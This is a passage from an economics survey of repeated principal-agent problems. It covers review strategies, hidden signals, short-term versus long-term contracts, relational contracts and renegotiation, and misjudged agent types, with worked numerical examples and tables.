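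Exact efficiency is also possible when part of the efficient frontier is straight, as in the prisoner's dilemma with cash payments, because players can transfer value to one another without loss. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, give a sufficient condition for equilibria in which the players' expected future payoffs always stay on a straight part of the frontier. Punishing one player there always benefits another, so the players would never all agree to cancel a punishment. Radner's principal and agent, by contrast, would both gain by cancelling a penalty phase.

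## How much evidence to collect before acting on it

Radner's principal waits until the end of a review period to react to the agent's results, whereas Spear and Srivastava's principal adjusts what she owes him after every result. A longer review lets the principal judge the agent's effort more accurately. But each period then has little effect on whether he passes, so the punishment for failing must be larger. An agent who can see his running total of results will also adjust his effort to it.

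### Rare and severe penalties

Waiting for more evidence works best when the agent can't adjust his effort in response to earlier results. Georgiadis describes a case, analysed by Mirrlees in 1975, in which the agent chooses his effort once and that choice affects a long series of results. The principal pays a flat wage unless total output falls in the far lower tail of its distribution, in which case she imposes a harsh penalty. As the number of results grows, this contract approaches the first best, which is what she could achieve if she saw his effort.

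Suppose total output is normally distributed and the principal punishes the agent when it falls more than z standard deviations below its average under the agreed effort. Slacking that lowers average output by a small fraction s of a standard deviation raises the chance of punishment by sφ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff. If this slacking saves the agent s units of utility, the penalty must be at least 1/φ(z) units to deter it.

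| Cutoff z | Chance of punishing a diligent agent | Penalty needed | Diligent agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 4.1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 18.5 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 226 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | about 670,000 | 0.19 |

As the cutoff z rises, the expected loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/z, but the required penalty grows very rapidly. Pooling results over T periods reduces the loss with a much smaller increase in the penalty. The standard deviation of the total grows with √T, so slacking in one period has less effect on the probability of failing the test, and the penalty must be √T times as large. But the principal applies the test only once every T periods, so the expected loss per period falls by a factor of √T. With 900 periods and z = 3, the penalty is about 6,800 and the expected loss is 0.01 per period.

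### When the agent can see the count

In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) studied an agent who works for many periods and can respond to his results as they come in. He consumes only at the end, and his attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on his wealth. Under the best contract, his pay is a linear function of the number of times each kind of event, such as a success or an accident, occurs. Each success therefore adds the same amount to his pay, whenever it occurs.

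In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, past results don't change the agent's attitude to risk, so the principal has no reason to vary the agent's incentives over time. A penalty for results below a cutoff, such as Radner's quota, would make those incentives vary a great deal. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the contract's linear form partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which would let him exploit a more complicated rule. They also write, in a summary of the paper, that a good rule must work well in a range of circumstances.

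In their continuous-time version, the agent controls the average rate of output, and small random fluctuations hide what he is doing. The principal's problem then has the same solution as a one-period problem with normally distributed output and linear pay. Suppose effort a costs the agent a²/2 in money per period, the variance of output is σ², and r measures his aversion to risk. If he keeps a share s of output, he chooses a = s, and the risk costs him rσ²s²/2. The total surplus per period is

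s − s²/2 − rσ²s²/2,

which is largest at s = 1/(1 + rσ²). If rσ² = 1, he keeps half of the output and works half as hard as he would in the first best. The surplus is 0.25 per period instead of 0.5, however long the contract lasts.

The principal could do much better by hiding the results from the agent. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, point out that she could then pool all the periods, as in Mirrlees's scheme, and her profit would approach the first best as the number of periods grew. If the agent sees the results, her profit stays a fixed distance below the first best. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024) found a similar difference in a one-period model with many signals, where profit approaches the first best much faster under a review than under a linear contract.

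### Patience, frequency and delay

If players can see one another's actions, becoming more patient, acting more often and learning about past actions sooner all have the same effect, because each reduces what a player can gain by cheating before the others respond. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that the effects differ when monitoring is imperfect. Greater patience, meaning a lower interest rate, always makes cooperation easier, but once the rate is low, acting more often or releasing information sooner makes it harder.

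The noisy prisoner's dilemma can illustrate this, with its payoffs now earned per month. The players can only punish each other together, and they do so after a particular signal. Let ℓ be the probability of that signal if one player defects, divided by its probability if both cooperate. The best payoff that patient players can get by punishing this signal is

1 − 1/(ℓ − 1).

Suppose the signals are bad news, such as accidents, which occur at a rate of 0.1 a month if both players cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. If the players can change their actions at any moment, they can respond only to single accidents, so the likelihood ratio ℓ is 5 and the payoff is 0.75. If they must keep the same action for a month, they can ignore single accidents and punish only after a month with two or more. Such a month is about 19 times as likely if one player defects, and the payoff rises to 0.945. The punishment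 must be larger, but players with a monthly δ of about 0.93 are patient enough to support it.

When the signals are good news, reacting quickly can make cooperation impossible. Suppose successes occur at a rate of 0.5 a month if both players cooperate and 0.1 if one defects. The strongest evidence of cheating is now a period with no success, which is ℓ = e^(0.4D) times as likely if one player defects, where D is the length of the period in months. With five-month periods, the payoff is 0.843. With periods shorter than about 1.73 months, the formula gives a negative number, so the players can't cooperate however patient they are. This is because a very short period without a success is almost as likely when both cooperate as when one defects.

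Radner reports a similar result for partners who divide their output in fixed proportions. If the time between actions is short enough, they can do no better than the one-period equilibrium.

The players can also keep acting every period but delay the release of the signals. In the earlier version of the game, each period's signal is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. If the players see the signals only after T periods and punish only if all T are bad, a single defection makes punishment five times as likely, whatever T is. The expected loss from punishment is then about 0.25 per batch of T periods instead of 0.25 per period.

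| Periods per batch | Expected loss per period | Punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 250 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 250,000 |

The table ignores discounting within a batch and measures the punishment in periods of lost cooperation. Defecting twice makes an all-bad batch 25 times as likely, so the punishment that deters one defection also deters several. But the players must not see the signals until the batch ends. If they saw a good signal before then, they would know they wouldn't be punished and would defect for the rest of the batch.

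### A limit on cumulative losses

A principal who can't hide the record can still use a simple rule like Radner's bankruptcy strategy. In *Optimal Principal Agent Contracts for a Class of Incentive Schemes*, Dutta and Radner (1994) characterise the best contracts in which the agent earns a constant wage and keeps his job as long as his cumulative losses, measured against a set rate of output, never exceed a maximum. They also characterise the rate at which these contracts approach efficiency.

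We can roughly bound this rate in the running example, where the agreed effort is 5/6. Suppose the principal requires 5/6 − ε successes per period and dismisses the agent if he ever falls more than L successes behind. After dismissal, both players get their one-period payoffs.

While the agent keeps his job, the principal misses out on at most about ε + (1 − δ)L successes per period. The term (1 − δ)L is small for a patient principal because L limits the agent's total shortfall rather than his shortfall in each period. An agent who works as agreed beats the requirement by ε per period on average, so the chance that bad luck ever gets him fired is roughly e^(−14.4εL).

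A larger ε or L protects the agent but costs the principal more. At δ = 0.9999, ε = 0.0057 and L = 57 limit an honest agent's risk of dismissal to about 1% and the principal's loss from missing successes to about 0.011 per period. A selfish agent may run a greater risk of dismissal, but this adds at most a loss of similar size, because he won't risk his job unless his gain from slacking makes it worthwhile. Balancing the two considerations in general gives a loss of at most order

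√((1 − δ) log(1/(1 − δ))).

"Order" here means the loss is at most some constant times this expression when δ is close to 1. The log is the natural logarithm.

### The cost of working with public signals

To judge such a rate, we need to know how quickly the best possible equilibrium approaches efficiency. In *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?*, Hörner and Takahashi (2016) studied this for games with finitely many actions and public signals that distinguish the players' deviations. They found that the loss is generally of order (1 − δ)^(1/2) for payoffs that give every player more than he could secure alone. At δ = 0.98, which economists often use for annual decisions, this expression is about 14%, but the actual loss also depends on a constant that Hörner and Takahashi did not estimate.

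A prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 2 illustrates the reason. The feasible payoffs form a polygon with a corner at (2, 2). If the equilibrium payoffs come within a distance d of this corner, the edge of the equilibrium set must bend sharply to fit inside the corner, like a circle with a radius of about d.

A player who defects gains an amount of order 1 − δ on the scale of the whole game, so his promised payoffs must differ by at least that much between signals. But these promises can't fall far inside the edge, because today's payoff exceeds the average payoff by only about d and has weight 1 − δ, so it can make up for a shortfall of only about d(1 − δ). On a circle of radius d, two points this close to the edge are at most about d(1 − δ)^(1/2) apart. That distance must be at least 1 − δ, so d must be at least of order (1 − δ)^(1/2).

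Convergence can be slower for other payoffs. If a player gets only what he could secure alone, the distance can be of order (1 − δ)^(1/4), which is about 38% at δ = 0.98. Hörner and Takahashi left open whether players could approach efficiency faster with strategies that depend on private information.

### Hiding the results

Sugaya and Wolitzky settled this question by comparing two versions of the same game. In the public game, everyone sees each signal and strategies depend only on these signals. In the blind game, only a principal or mediator sees them. She can commit to a plan and privately recommends an action to each player. She can reproduce any equilibrium of the public game, and she may achieve more because players who don't know the past signals have fewer ways to exploit them.

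In the blind game, a player doesn't observe even his own payoff. Most employers couldn't hide that much, so the game tests what secrecy can achieve under more favorable conditions than they could create.

The calculation for Mirrlees's scheme suggests an answer for games with finitely many actions. Suppose the principal pools T periods, where T is about 1/(1 − δ). Waiting much longer would make the punishment too remote. Even permanent punishment then costs a player only about T periods' worth of payoffs. The test needs a penalty of about √T/φ(z), so φ(z) can't be much smaller than 1/√T. Because the normal curve falls so steeply, z can't be much larger than √(log T). The loss per period is about 1/(z√T), which is of order

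((1 − δ) / (−log(1 − δ)))^(1/2).

Public signals give (1 − δ)^(1/2), so secrecy improves the result by a factor of order (−log(1 − δ))^(1/2).

| δ | (1 − δ)^(1/2), public signals | Improvement factor | Hidden signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.047 |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | 3.0 | 0.0033 |

These figures show how slowly the advantage of secrecy grows as δ approaches 1. Doubling the factor from 2.1 would require a δ of about 0.99999999. The figures leave out the constants, so they don't predict the actual losses.

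Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no other use of hidden signals can improve on this order. They also construct a game in which a review achieves it. In this game, two players get 2 each if both cooperate, and only the first is tempted to defect. Each player has his own signal, which is good with probability 1/2 if he cooperates and 1/4 if he defects.

### Why more evidence does not accumulate faster

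The proof measures how strongly each result supports the claim that a player has complied. For a result y, the agreed action a and a deviation a′, this is the likelihood ratio difference

(p(y | a) − p(y | a′)) / p(y | a),

where p is the probability of the result. In the running example, suppose the agent might let his effort slip from 5/6 to 3/4. A success then counts for 0.1 in his favour and a failure for 0.5 against him. If he works as agreed, these average exactly zero, so their running total is a martingale. Over 900 periods the total has a standard deviation of 6.7. If he slips throughout, it averages −45.

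A reward deters slacking only if it is correlated with this evidence. In any equilibrium, the gain from deviating in one period can't exceed the expected product of that period's likelihood ratio difference and the player's discounted later payoffs relative to the target. The principal would therefore like to save her rewards and punishments for histories in which the running total is very large. But such histories are so rare when everyone complies that rewards and punishments saved for them provide little incentive on average. Under the theorem's assumptions, the chance that the total lies more than z standard deviations from zero is at most about 2e^(−z²/2).

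The best way to use the evidence depends on how much is lost by moving a player's payoff away from its target. If x is the size of the move and Λ is the running total of the evidence, the benefit to incentives is proportional to Λx.

At a corner of the set of feasible payoffs, the loss is proportional to the size of x, so even a small move is noticeably wasteful. The principal therefore does best to leave payoffs alone until Λ passes a threshold and then react strongly, much as she does in a review. Hiding the signals helps because players then can't see Λ approaching the threshold.

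On a smoothly curved frontier, the loss is proportional to x², so small moves cause almost no loss. The best x is then proportional to Λ. Since Λ is a sum of evidence from separate periods, the principal can respond to each result as it arrives. She can do this equally well when the signals are public. The loss is of order 1 − δ in both games, and hiding the signals changes it by at most a constant factor.

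### The principal and agent

In the standard principal-agent problem, even the constant is the same. Let F(v) be the principal's payoff in the first best when the agent gets v. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that for very patient players her loss, with or without feedback, is approximately

((1 − δ)/δ) × (Q′(a)²/I(a)) × |F″(v)|/2.

Q′(a) is the agent's marginal cost of effort, which determines how strong his incentives must be. I(a) is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one result reveals about a small change in effort. F″(v) measures how much value the principal loses by making the agent's utility vary. Doubling the information per result halves the loss.

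For the target pair in the running example, Q′(a) is 0.833. With success and failure as the only outcomes, I(a) is 1/(a(1 − a)), or 7.2, and |F″(v)| is about 0.93. The loss is therefore about 0.045(1 − δ)/δ, which agrees with the earlier estimates for δ = 0.9 and 0.99. At δ = 0.9999, it is less than 0.000005, far below the bound of 0.011 from missing successes under the simple dismissal rule.

The principal can come this close in public if she pays the first-best wage for the utility she currently owes the agent and motivates him only through small changes in that promised utility. The promised utility stays nearly constant for a long time, so she would have little to conceal from him.

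The result holds only if the agent's marginal utility falls fast enough as he gets richer. If it fell too slowly, occasional large rewards would motivate him cheaply, and a hidden review might reduce the loss by more. The square-root utility in the running example only just meets this condition. The proof also excludes signals that are very informative too often, and any outcome that could occur only if the agent had slacked.

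### Why earlier papers found large gains

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent consumes only once, so the principal can't spread his rewards over later periods and can use long-run evidence only through the final payment. Hiding interim results from the agent is therefore very valuable, because it lets her replace the linear contract with a review. The same applies to any single project that unfolds gradually. In a repeated relationship, she can reward today's result with slightly better terms in many later periods, which already makes most of the risk easy for the agent to bear.

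The players studied by Pearce and colleagues do interact repeatedly, but their shared signals don't reveal who cheated, so every punishment destroys value. Releasing the signals in batches lets them punish less often. When the signals do distinguish the players, batching improves accuracy just as much, but it also requires larger rewards and punishments. These larger transfers waste more value, which nearly cancels the gain.

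The theorem also implies little about impatient players. In a 2018 paper on firms that collude in several markets at once, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that secrecy could be very valuable when δ was well below 1. Feedback can have other effects when an agent learns from it about his own ability or whether a project is finished, since both affect what he should do next even without any reward.

Acting more often doesn't restore the advantage of secrecy. As periods get shorter, players discount less between them, but each signal usually becomes less informative. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that their general bounds still hold with (1 − δ)/K in place of 1 − δ, where K measures the precision of one period's signal. In the standard case of increasingly frequent actions, δ approaches 1 and K approaches 0 together, so this ratio stays constant and the bounds don't shrink.

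Hiding results also tempts the principal to understate the agent's record to avoid paying him, if only she knows how often he succeeded. The blind game rules this out by assuming she can commit to her plan.

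## Whether the parties must be able to bind themselves

Rogerson also assumes that the principal can commit to a plan, as do Spear and Srivastava. In practice, employers revise their terms, workers leave, and courts can't enforce promises about things they can't verify. Malcomson and Spinnewyn show that this matters only if a long contract would sometimes hold the principal or the agent to less than that player could get by negotiating a new short contract at the time. Otherwise, a series of short contracts can do as well.

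Under Rogerson's contract, either player may later want to back out. In the earlier two-period example, where u(w) = 2√w, the agent could get a utility of 1.8 per period elsewhere. Under the contract, he expects 2.1 in the second period if he succeeds in the first and 1.5 if he fails. After a success, the principal would like to replace the contract with one worth 1.8 to him, which would cut the wage she expects to pay in the second period from 1.53 to 1.19. After a failure, the agent would like to leave because he could do better elsewhere.

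### Paying now instead of promising

A principal who can't bind herself to pay the agent later can pay him now and have him save the money. Suppose the agent can save and borrow without interest, the principal sees his balance, and each one-period contract can specify how much he saves. His alternative is a job that takes no effort and pays 0.81 per period, which is worth 1.8 to him. Two successive one-period contracts can then replace the two-period contract.

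| First result | First wage | First-period spending | Savings | Second wage after success | Second wage after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.73 | 1.44 | 0.29 | 1.96 | 0.52 |
| Failure | 0.56 | 0.81 | −0.25 | 1.69 | 0.61 |

After a first success, the agent enters the second period with savings of 0.29. He could take the other job and spend 1.10, which is worth 2.1 to him, so the principal has to offer a contract worth 2.1 to keep him. After a first failure, he has a debt of 0.25. The other job would leave him 0.56 to spend, which is worth 1.5 to him, so a contract worth 1.5 is enough. The long contract promised him these same values. In every case the agent spends what he would have spent under the long contract, and the principal pays the same expected total of 2.34.

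Second-period wages still differ, because a richer agent needs a larger bonus to work. But the principal can calculate them from the agent's bank balance without looking at his past performance. The lecture notes *Dynamic Moral Hazard* describe this as splitting the problem in two, with wages providing the incentives and savings smoothing consumption.

The principal makes no long-term commitment here. Malcomson and Spinnewyn show that the agent needn't make one either if a short contract can punish him enough. In the example, his debt must therefore follow him to the other job. If he could escape it by leaving, he would never accept less than 1.8 for the second period, and the long contract would be better.

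### Four conditions

Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990), in *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, set out general conditions under which short contracts are enough.

The agent must be able to use a bank on the same terms as the principal. If he paid a higher interest rate than she did, she would be his cheapest lender, and she could lend to him only through a contract that covered both the loan and its repayment. Dilmé and Garrett note that the short contracts must also be able to specify what the agent consumes or saves. Otherwise, the agent in Rogerson's model would save more than the principal wants.

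Whenever the players sign a new contract, both must know everything that affects its value to each of them. This condition fails if effort has lasting effects. A trainee who idled last year knows that he is less likely to succeed this year, but his employer doesn't, so she can't tell what a new contract is worth to him. Salanie and Rey (1996), in *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information*, found that when agents have private information, short contracts that the players can renegotiate may still do as well as the best long contract that the players would never want to renegotiate.

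At every point in the relationship, it must also be impossible to make one player better off without making the other worse off. A long contract might threaten the agent with a future payoff so low that the principal would lose too, as can happen near the lowest payoffs in Spear and Srivastava's model. The players would never agree to such terms if they were negotiating afresh, so a series of short contracts can't include the threat.

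Finally, contracts must be able to use all the information that both players have. If a client can see that her lawyer's advice was good but can't prove it in court, no short contract can reward him for it, though the prospect of further work might.

### Saving in secret

*Repeated moral hazard: The role of memory, commitment, and the access to credit markets* (Chiappori, Macho and colleagues, 1994) gives two requirements for a series of one-period contracts to match the best long-term contract. The parties must not want to renegotiate the long-term contract partway through, and the one-period contracts must let the agent smooth his consumption efficiently. Both depend on the agent's access to credit.

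| Agent's access to credit | Does the best long contract survive renegotiation? | Can one-period contracts replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Savings that the principal can monitor | Yes | Yes |
| Savings that she can't monitor | Usually not | No |

Without access to credit, the agent can't spread a reward or a penalty over time himself, so only a long-term contract can do it. Secret savings cause a different problem, because they let him prepare to shirk.

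A simplified case from the same lecture notes shows how. The agent consumes in both periods but works only in the second, and he can borrow against his pay. As before, working lowers his utility by 0.3 and raises his chance of success from one-quarter to one-half. Suppose he gets 3.52 in total for success and 2.08 for failure. If he intends to work, he spends 1.27 in the first period, which leaves 2.25 for the second if he succeeds and 0.81 if he fails. That difference is just enough to make working worthwhile, so a principal who checked only his second-period incentives would expect him to work.

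But the agent can do slightly better by spending only 1.14 in the first period and then idling. The extra savings protect him against the failure that idling makes more likely, and his total utility rises from 4.350 to 4.357. To prevent this, the principal has to make the agent's pay riskier.

She can't do so if the players can renegotiate. Once an agent who intends to work has spent his 1.27 or so, the extra risk in his pay serves no purpose, and both players gain by removing it. An agent who expects this will spend less in the first period, accept the safer pay and shirk, so the principal can't rely on him to work. The exception is an agent whose aversion to risk doesn't depend on his wealth, because his savings don't affect how strongly a given bonus motivates him.

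### A promise worth keeping

All these contracts, short or long, need a court to enforce payment for results. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) studies the case where both players can see how well the agent performs but neither can prove it to a court. The court can then enforce a fixed wage or severance pay, but not a bonus for good work.

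Suppose the principal promises a bonus b for effort that costs the agent Q(a). Let A and P be the amounts that the agent and the principal each expect to gain, from next period on, by staying together instead of parting. The agent works if b + δA ≥ Q(a), and the principal pays if δP ≥ b. Adding the two conditions gives

δ(A + P) ≥ Q(a).

Some bonus satisfies both conditions if and only if the discounted future value of the relationship is at least as large as the cost of the effort. MacLeod and Malcomson prove that this inequality, together with the requirement that each player be willing to start, determines exactly what self-enforcing agreements can achieve in their model.

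The principal and agent can divide the future gain in any way, but the division affects the form of pay. An agent who gets none of the gain has nothing to lose by being dismissed, so the principal must offer him a bonus. If he gets all of it, she has no reason to honour a bonus, so he works to keep a well-paid job instead. The agreement must also have no known last period, or cooperation would unravel.

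MacLeod and Malcomson show that requiring the agent to post a bond, which he loses if dismissed, doesn't help, although economists had often suggested it. The bond gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but it gives the principal an equally large reason to dismiss him unfairly and keep the money.

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, extended the analysis to hidden effort. If the players are risk-neutral and can pay each other, the largest difference in pay that they can promise between good and bad results is

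b ≤ δ(A + P) = δg/(1 − δ),

where g is their joint gain per period. A fixed payment at the start of each period can give the whole gain to the principal, so that she has as much reason as possible to pay the bonus.

For example, suppose the agent's effort a is the probability of success, success is worth 1, effort costs 0.6a² in money, and the players could earn a combined 0.2 per period if they separated. The joint gain is then g = a − 0.6a² − 0.2, and efficient effort is 5/6. If the principal can see effort, the reward only has to cover the total cost of effort, 0.6a². If she sees only success or failure, the bonus must equal the marginal cost, 1.2a, which is larger.

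| | Effort visible | Effort hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reward needed for efficient effort | 0.417 | 1 |
| Lowest δ that supports any effort | 0.480 | 0.796 |
| Lowest δ that supports efficient effort | 0.658 | 0.822 |

At δ = 0.8 with hidden effort, the best arrangement the players can sustain is a bonus of 0.8 and an effort of 2/3. They gain 0.2 per period, so continuing the relationship is worth 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, exactly enough to make the principal pay the bonus. A bonus of 1 would produce efficient effort, but continuing would then be worth only 0.867, less than the bonus, so she would break her promise.

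Levin found that the best agreement can often keep the same terms in every period. The players are risk-neutral, so they can settle each result in cash at once and, unlike Rogerson's principal, gain nothing by spreading rewards over time. He also found that the agent's pay takes only two values, even when output can take many. Because the size of the bonus is limited, the principal creates the strongest incentive by paying the full bonus for every result that is good enough evidence of effort, and no bonus otherwise.

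### Savings when neither player can commit

A risk-averse agent who saves becomes harder to motivate, and a principal without commitment can't promise him unlimited pay to make up for it. Dilmé and Garrett (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, studied this problem in a model where the principal sees the agent's effort but may or may not see his savings. Any breach of the agreement ends both work and pay. At each date, the principal makes the payment due only if it is no more than her discounted future profits.

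If savings are private, the agent's most tempting plan is to work as agreed until some date while secretly saving more than expected, then stop working and live off the savings. As he works longer and earns more, an extra payment is worth less to him, so the principal must keep raising his pay to get the same effort.

Suppose the agent's utility from consuming c is ln c, effort e lowers his utility by e²/2 and earns the principal e, and his initial savings would let him consume 0.908 per period without working. The efficient arrangement is for him to exert effort of 0.8 and consume 1.25. If the principal can see his savings, she can pay him 0.342 every period, and she will keep paying only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.43. If she can't see them, she must keep him from saving up and leaving. Even the schedule that does this by paying him as early as possible has payments that rise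 towards 0.40, so δ must be at least 0.50.

When the players are less patient, the two cases develop in opposite directions. If savings are private, effort may stay constant at first but then falls forever, towards a level above zero. Higher pay for the same effort reduces the principal's later profits, which limits the pay she can credibly promise. Lower pay means less effort, which reduces profits further. The agent's pay falls while his savings grow.

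When savings are public, the principal can require the agent to spend more early on than the agent would like. As the agent becomes poorer, he is willing to work harder for a given payment, which makes the relationship more profitable. The prospect of these profits makes higher pay credible from the start. Effort and pay rise over time, and the arrangement approaches what is efficient for an agent with his reduced wealth.

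Dilmé and Garrett cite a similar idea from legal scholarship, Henderson and Spindler's 2004 argument that social norms against saving keep employees dependent on their jobs and so easier to motivate. The agent becomes poorer over time in both Thomas and Worrall's model and Dilmé and Garrett's, but in the latter this happens because the principal needs to make her own promises believable.

### Why not cancel the punishment?

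Self-enforcing agreements rely on a threat to stop cooperating instead of a court. But Radner's principal and agent would both gain by cancelling a penalty phase and starting a new review. An agent who expects this can idle through every review, so the principal would never offer the fixed wage.

MacLeod and Malcomson respond that players who are prepared to renegotiate should foresee this and make agreements that can survive it.

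Players can also renegotiate within a period, after the agent has worked but before anyone knows the result. In the one-period equilibrium of the running example, the agent's risky pay costs the principal 0.192 on average but is worth only as much to him as a sure 0.111. Once he has worked, both would prefer a sure wage of, say, 0.15. But if he expects to get one, he has no reason to work. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1990 that when such renegotiation is possible, the agent chooses his effort at random, because the principal would insure him fully if she were certain that he had worked.

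However, Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991 that this kind of renegotiation helps if the principal can see effort that a court can't verify. She can offer the agent a sure wage equal to what his risky pay is worth to him, given the effort he made. Harder work gets him a better offer, so he keeps his incentive but bears no risk.

### Punishments that benefit someone

In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin defined an equilibrium of a repeated game as weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another. Equilibria that rely on Radner's penalty phase, the price wars in Green and Porter's cartel, or the punishment in Levin's noisy prisoner's dilemma fail this test. If players always act alike, any punishment hurts them all, so an equilibrium that passes the test can be no better for them than a one-period equilibrium.

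A principal and agent can do better, because they can punish one player in a way that benefits the other. The earlier probation scheme, for δ = 0.9, punishes the agent this way, because the principal gets more during the agent's probation than on regular terms. Only the response to a breach by the principal fails the test, since returning to the one-period equilibrium makes both players worse off than on regular terms. The players can replace that response with terms generous to the agent.

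| Terms | Wage for success | Effort | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.413 | 0.220 |
| Probation | 0 | 0.50 | 0.437 | 0.125 |
| Generous | 0.518 | 0.82 | 0.401 | 0.236 |

Under generous terms, a failure carries a 10% chance of probation. If the principal announces a different scheme, the agent acts in his short-term interest for that period, and generous terms apply from the next one. The principal then gets at most 0.385 for that period and 0.401 afterwards, for a normalised payoff of at most 0.399, which is less than she gets by complying under any of the three sets of terms. Switching from any set of terms to another would make one of the players worse off, so they never both want to switch.

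The test is weak because it compares only payoffs within the same agreement. Other equilibria at δ = 0.9 give both players higher payoffs than these regular terms do, and players who can renegotiate might move to one of them. Stronger versions also compare the agreement with such alternatives.

Cash payments make the problem easier to solve. After a breach in Levin's model, the players can keep the same effort and bonus but change the fixed payment so that the injured party gets the whole gain from continuing. The offender gets no more than he would if the relationship ended, so the deterrent is as strong as ending it. Since no value is lost, the players cannot both gain by renegotiating.

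A market can also make the threat of dismissal credible. If the principal can easily hire someone else, dismissing the agent hardly hurts her, so she has little reason to forgive him. But MacLeod and Malcomson point out that an agent who can easily find another job has less to fear from dismissal.

They also consider renegotiation in a whole labour market with identical workers and identical jobs. Without renegotiation, unemployed workers and unfilled jobs can exist side by side, even though both sides know of agreements that would benefit them, because neither trusts the other to keep one. If agreements must be renegotiation-proof, either every worker has a job or every job has a worker. Who gets the gain still depends on what people believe others will do.

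### Financing a project without commitment

*Dynamic Moral Hazard without Commitment* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2016) distinguishes two powers that a principal loses when she can't commit. In the model, she finances a project each period and chooses its scale and how to pay the agent. If the project succeeds, the agent can secretly keep the proceeds.

Patient players lose little if they cannot make binding promises. Some equilibria give them such low payoffs that the threat of moving to one can replace commitment. The renegotiation objection is that both players might prefer to abandon such an equilibrium once they were in it.

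The principal's freedom to change the project's scale each period has a larger effect. Even if the relationship starts in her favourite equilibrium, it eventually settles into repeating the one-period equilibrium, in which she runs the project at full scale and rewards the agent only with immediate payments. By contrast, in the earlier example based on Spear and Srivastava's method, a principal who could commit deferred nine-tenths of the agent's incentive in every period.

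## How the agent's preferences and private type shape the strategy

The principal can set a sensible quota, wage and penalty only if she can predict how the agent will respond. In the models so far, she has known enough about him to do this. If she misjudges how much he dislikes effort, a review strategy that would be close to efficient with a different agent can leave the pair worse off than if they had never tried to cooperate.

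### What the principal needs to know

Let the agent's cost of effort be ka²/2, so a higher k makes every level of effort more costly to him. The running example has so far used k = 1.

The cost of effort and the agent's patience both enter the incentive constraint. Suppose the principal reviews him every R periods and a failed review ends cooperation for good. He gets 0.6 per period while idling, h per period from honest work and v\* per period once cooperation has ended. He prefers honest work to idling only if

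δᴿ ≥ (0.6 − h) / (0.6 − v\*).

A higher disutility of effort, k, lowers h, so the agent has to be more patient to keep working. The threshold for δᴿ is 0.80 when k is 1 and 0.90 when k is 1.2. Overestimating the agent's patience is as damaging as underestimating his disutility of effort. For instance, with R = 900 and δ = 0.999, δᴿ is 0.41, which is below the 0.80 threshold, so an agent with k = 1 idles.

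Patience can also vary over time. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) studies borrowers who privately learn each period how much they care about the future. Lenders let a borrower who turns out to be impatient consume earlier, but on worse terms.

Risk aversion determines how much incentives cost the principal. To get effort a in a single period, she must make success worth ka more to the agent than failure. With P(w) = √w, she must pay z² to give him utility z, so making his utility uncertain raises her expected wage cost by the variance of his utility, k²a³(1 − a), for the same average utility. For k = 1 and a = 0.577, this is the loss of 0.081 in the one-period equilibrium. Doubling k at the same effort quadruples the loss.

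The agent's outside option limits what the principal can promise or threaten. Her first promise must be worth at least as much to him as his best alternative, and if he can leave at any time, every later promise must be too. Suppose he could get 0.2 per period in another job. He would quit rather than accept a penalty phase worth 0.167, so failing a review would lower his payoff by 0.053 per period instead of 0.086. The required δᴿ would rise from 0.80 to 0.87.

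### A quota for the wrong agent

Suppose the principal designs her review strategy for an agent with k = 1. She pays 0.36 per period, expects an effort of 5/6, and offers 1/3 for each success during the penalty phase. The table shows how agents with other costs fare under these terms.

| k | Payoff from working at 5/6 | Payoff in the penalty phase | Lowest δᴿ that deters idling |
|---|---|---|---|
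| 1/2 | 0.426 | 0.327 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.167 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.183 | 0.139 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.094 | 0.083 | none |

An agent with k = 2 is better off in the penalty phase than working as agreed, so the threat of a penalty gives him no reason to work. Making the penalty phase longer or the agent more patient cannot change this. With reviews of 900 periods and penalties of 9,000, a very patient agent of this type idles through every review and gets an average payoff of 0.130. The principal averages 0.142, less than the 0.192 she would get by offering him the one-period scheme in every period. The penalty stops being a punishment once k reaches about 1.38.

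Cooperation with this agent is still possible on other terms. A wage of 0.20 and an effort of 0.56 would give the principal 0.359 and the agent 0.135, more than each gets in their one-period equilibrium. But the principal may not realise that she needs different terms, because an impatient agent with k = 1 would fail every review too. She gets better evidence from the penalty phase, when an agent with k = 2 succeeds in about 29% of periods, compared with 58% for an agent with k = 1. Radner's principal doesn't use this evidence. If she did, an agent who knew it might behave differently.

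With k = 1/2 the scheme works, but it wastes the agent's ability. Full effort would be efficient and would raise the principal's payoff from 0.473 to 0.64 while still leaving the agent with 0.35. The agent does just enough to pass because the quota doesn't require full effort.

A principal who knew that k was 1/2 wouldn't need reviews. At full effort this agent never fails, so paying him by results exposes him to no risk. She could offer 0.25 for each success and nothing for failure. He would work at full effort, and she would get 0.75 while he got 0.25. He therefore has a good reason to keep her from learning k.

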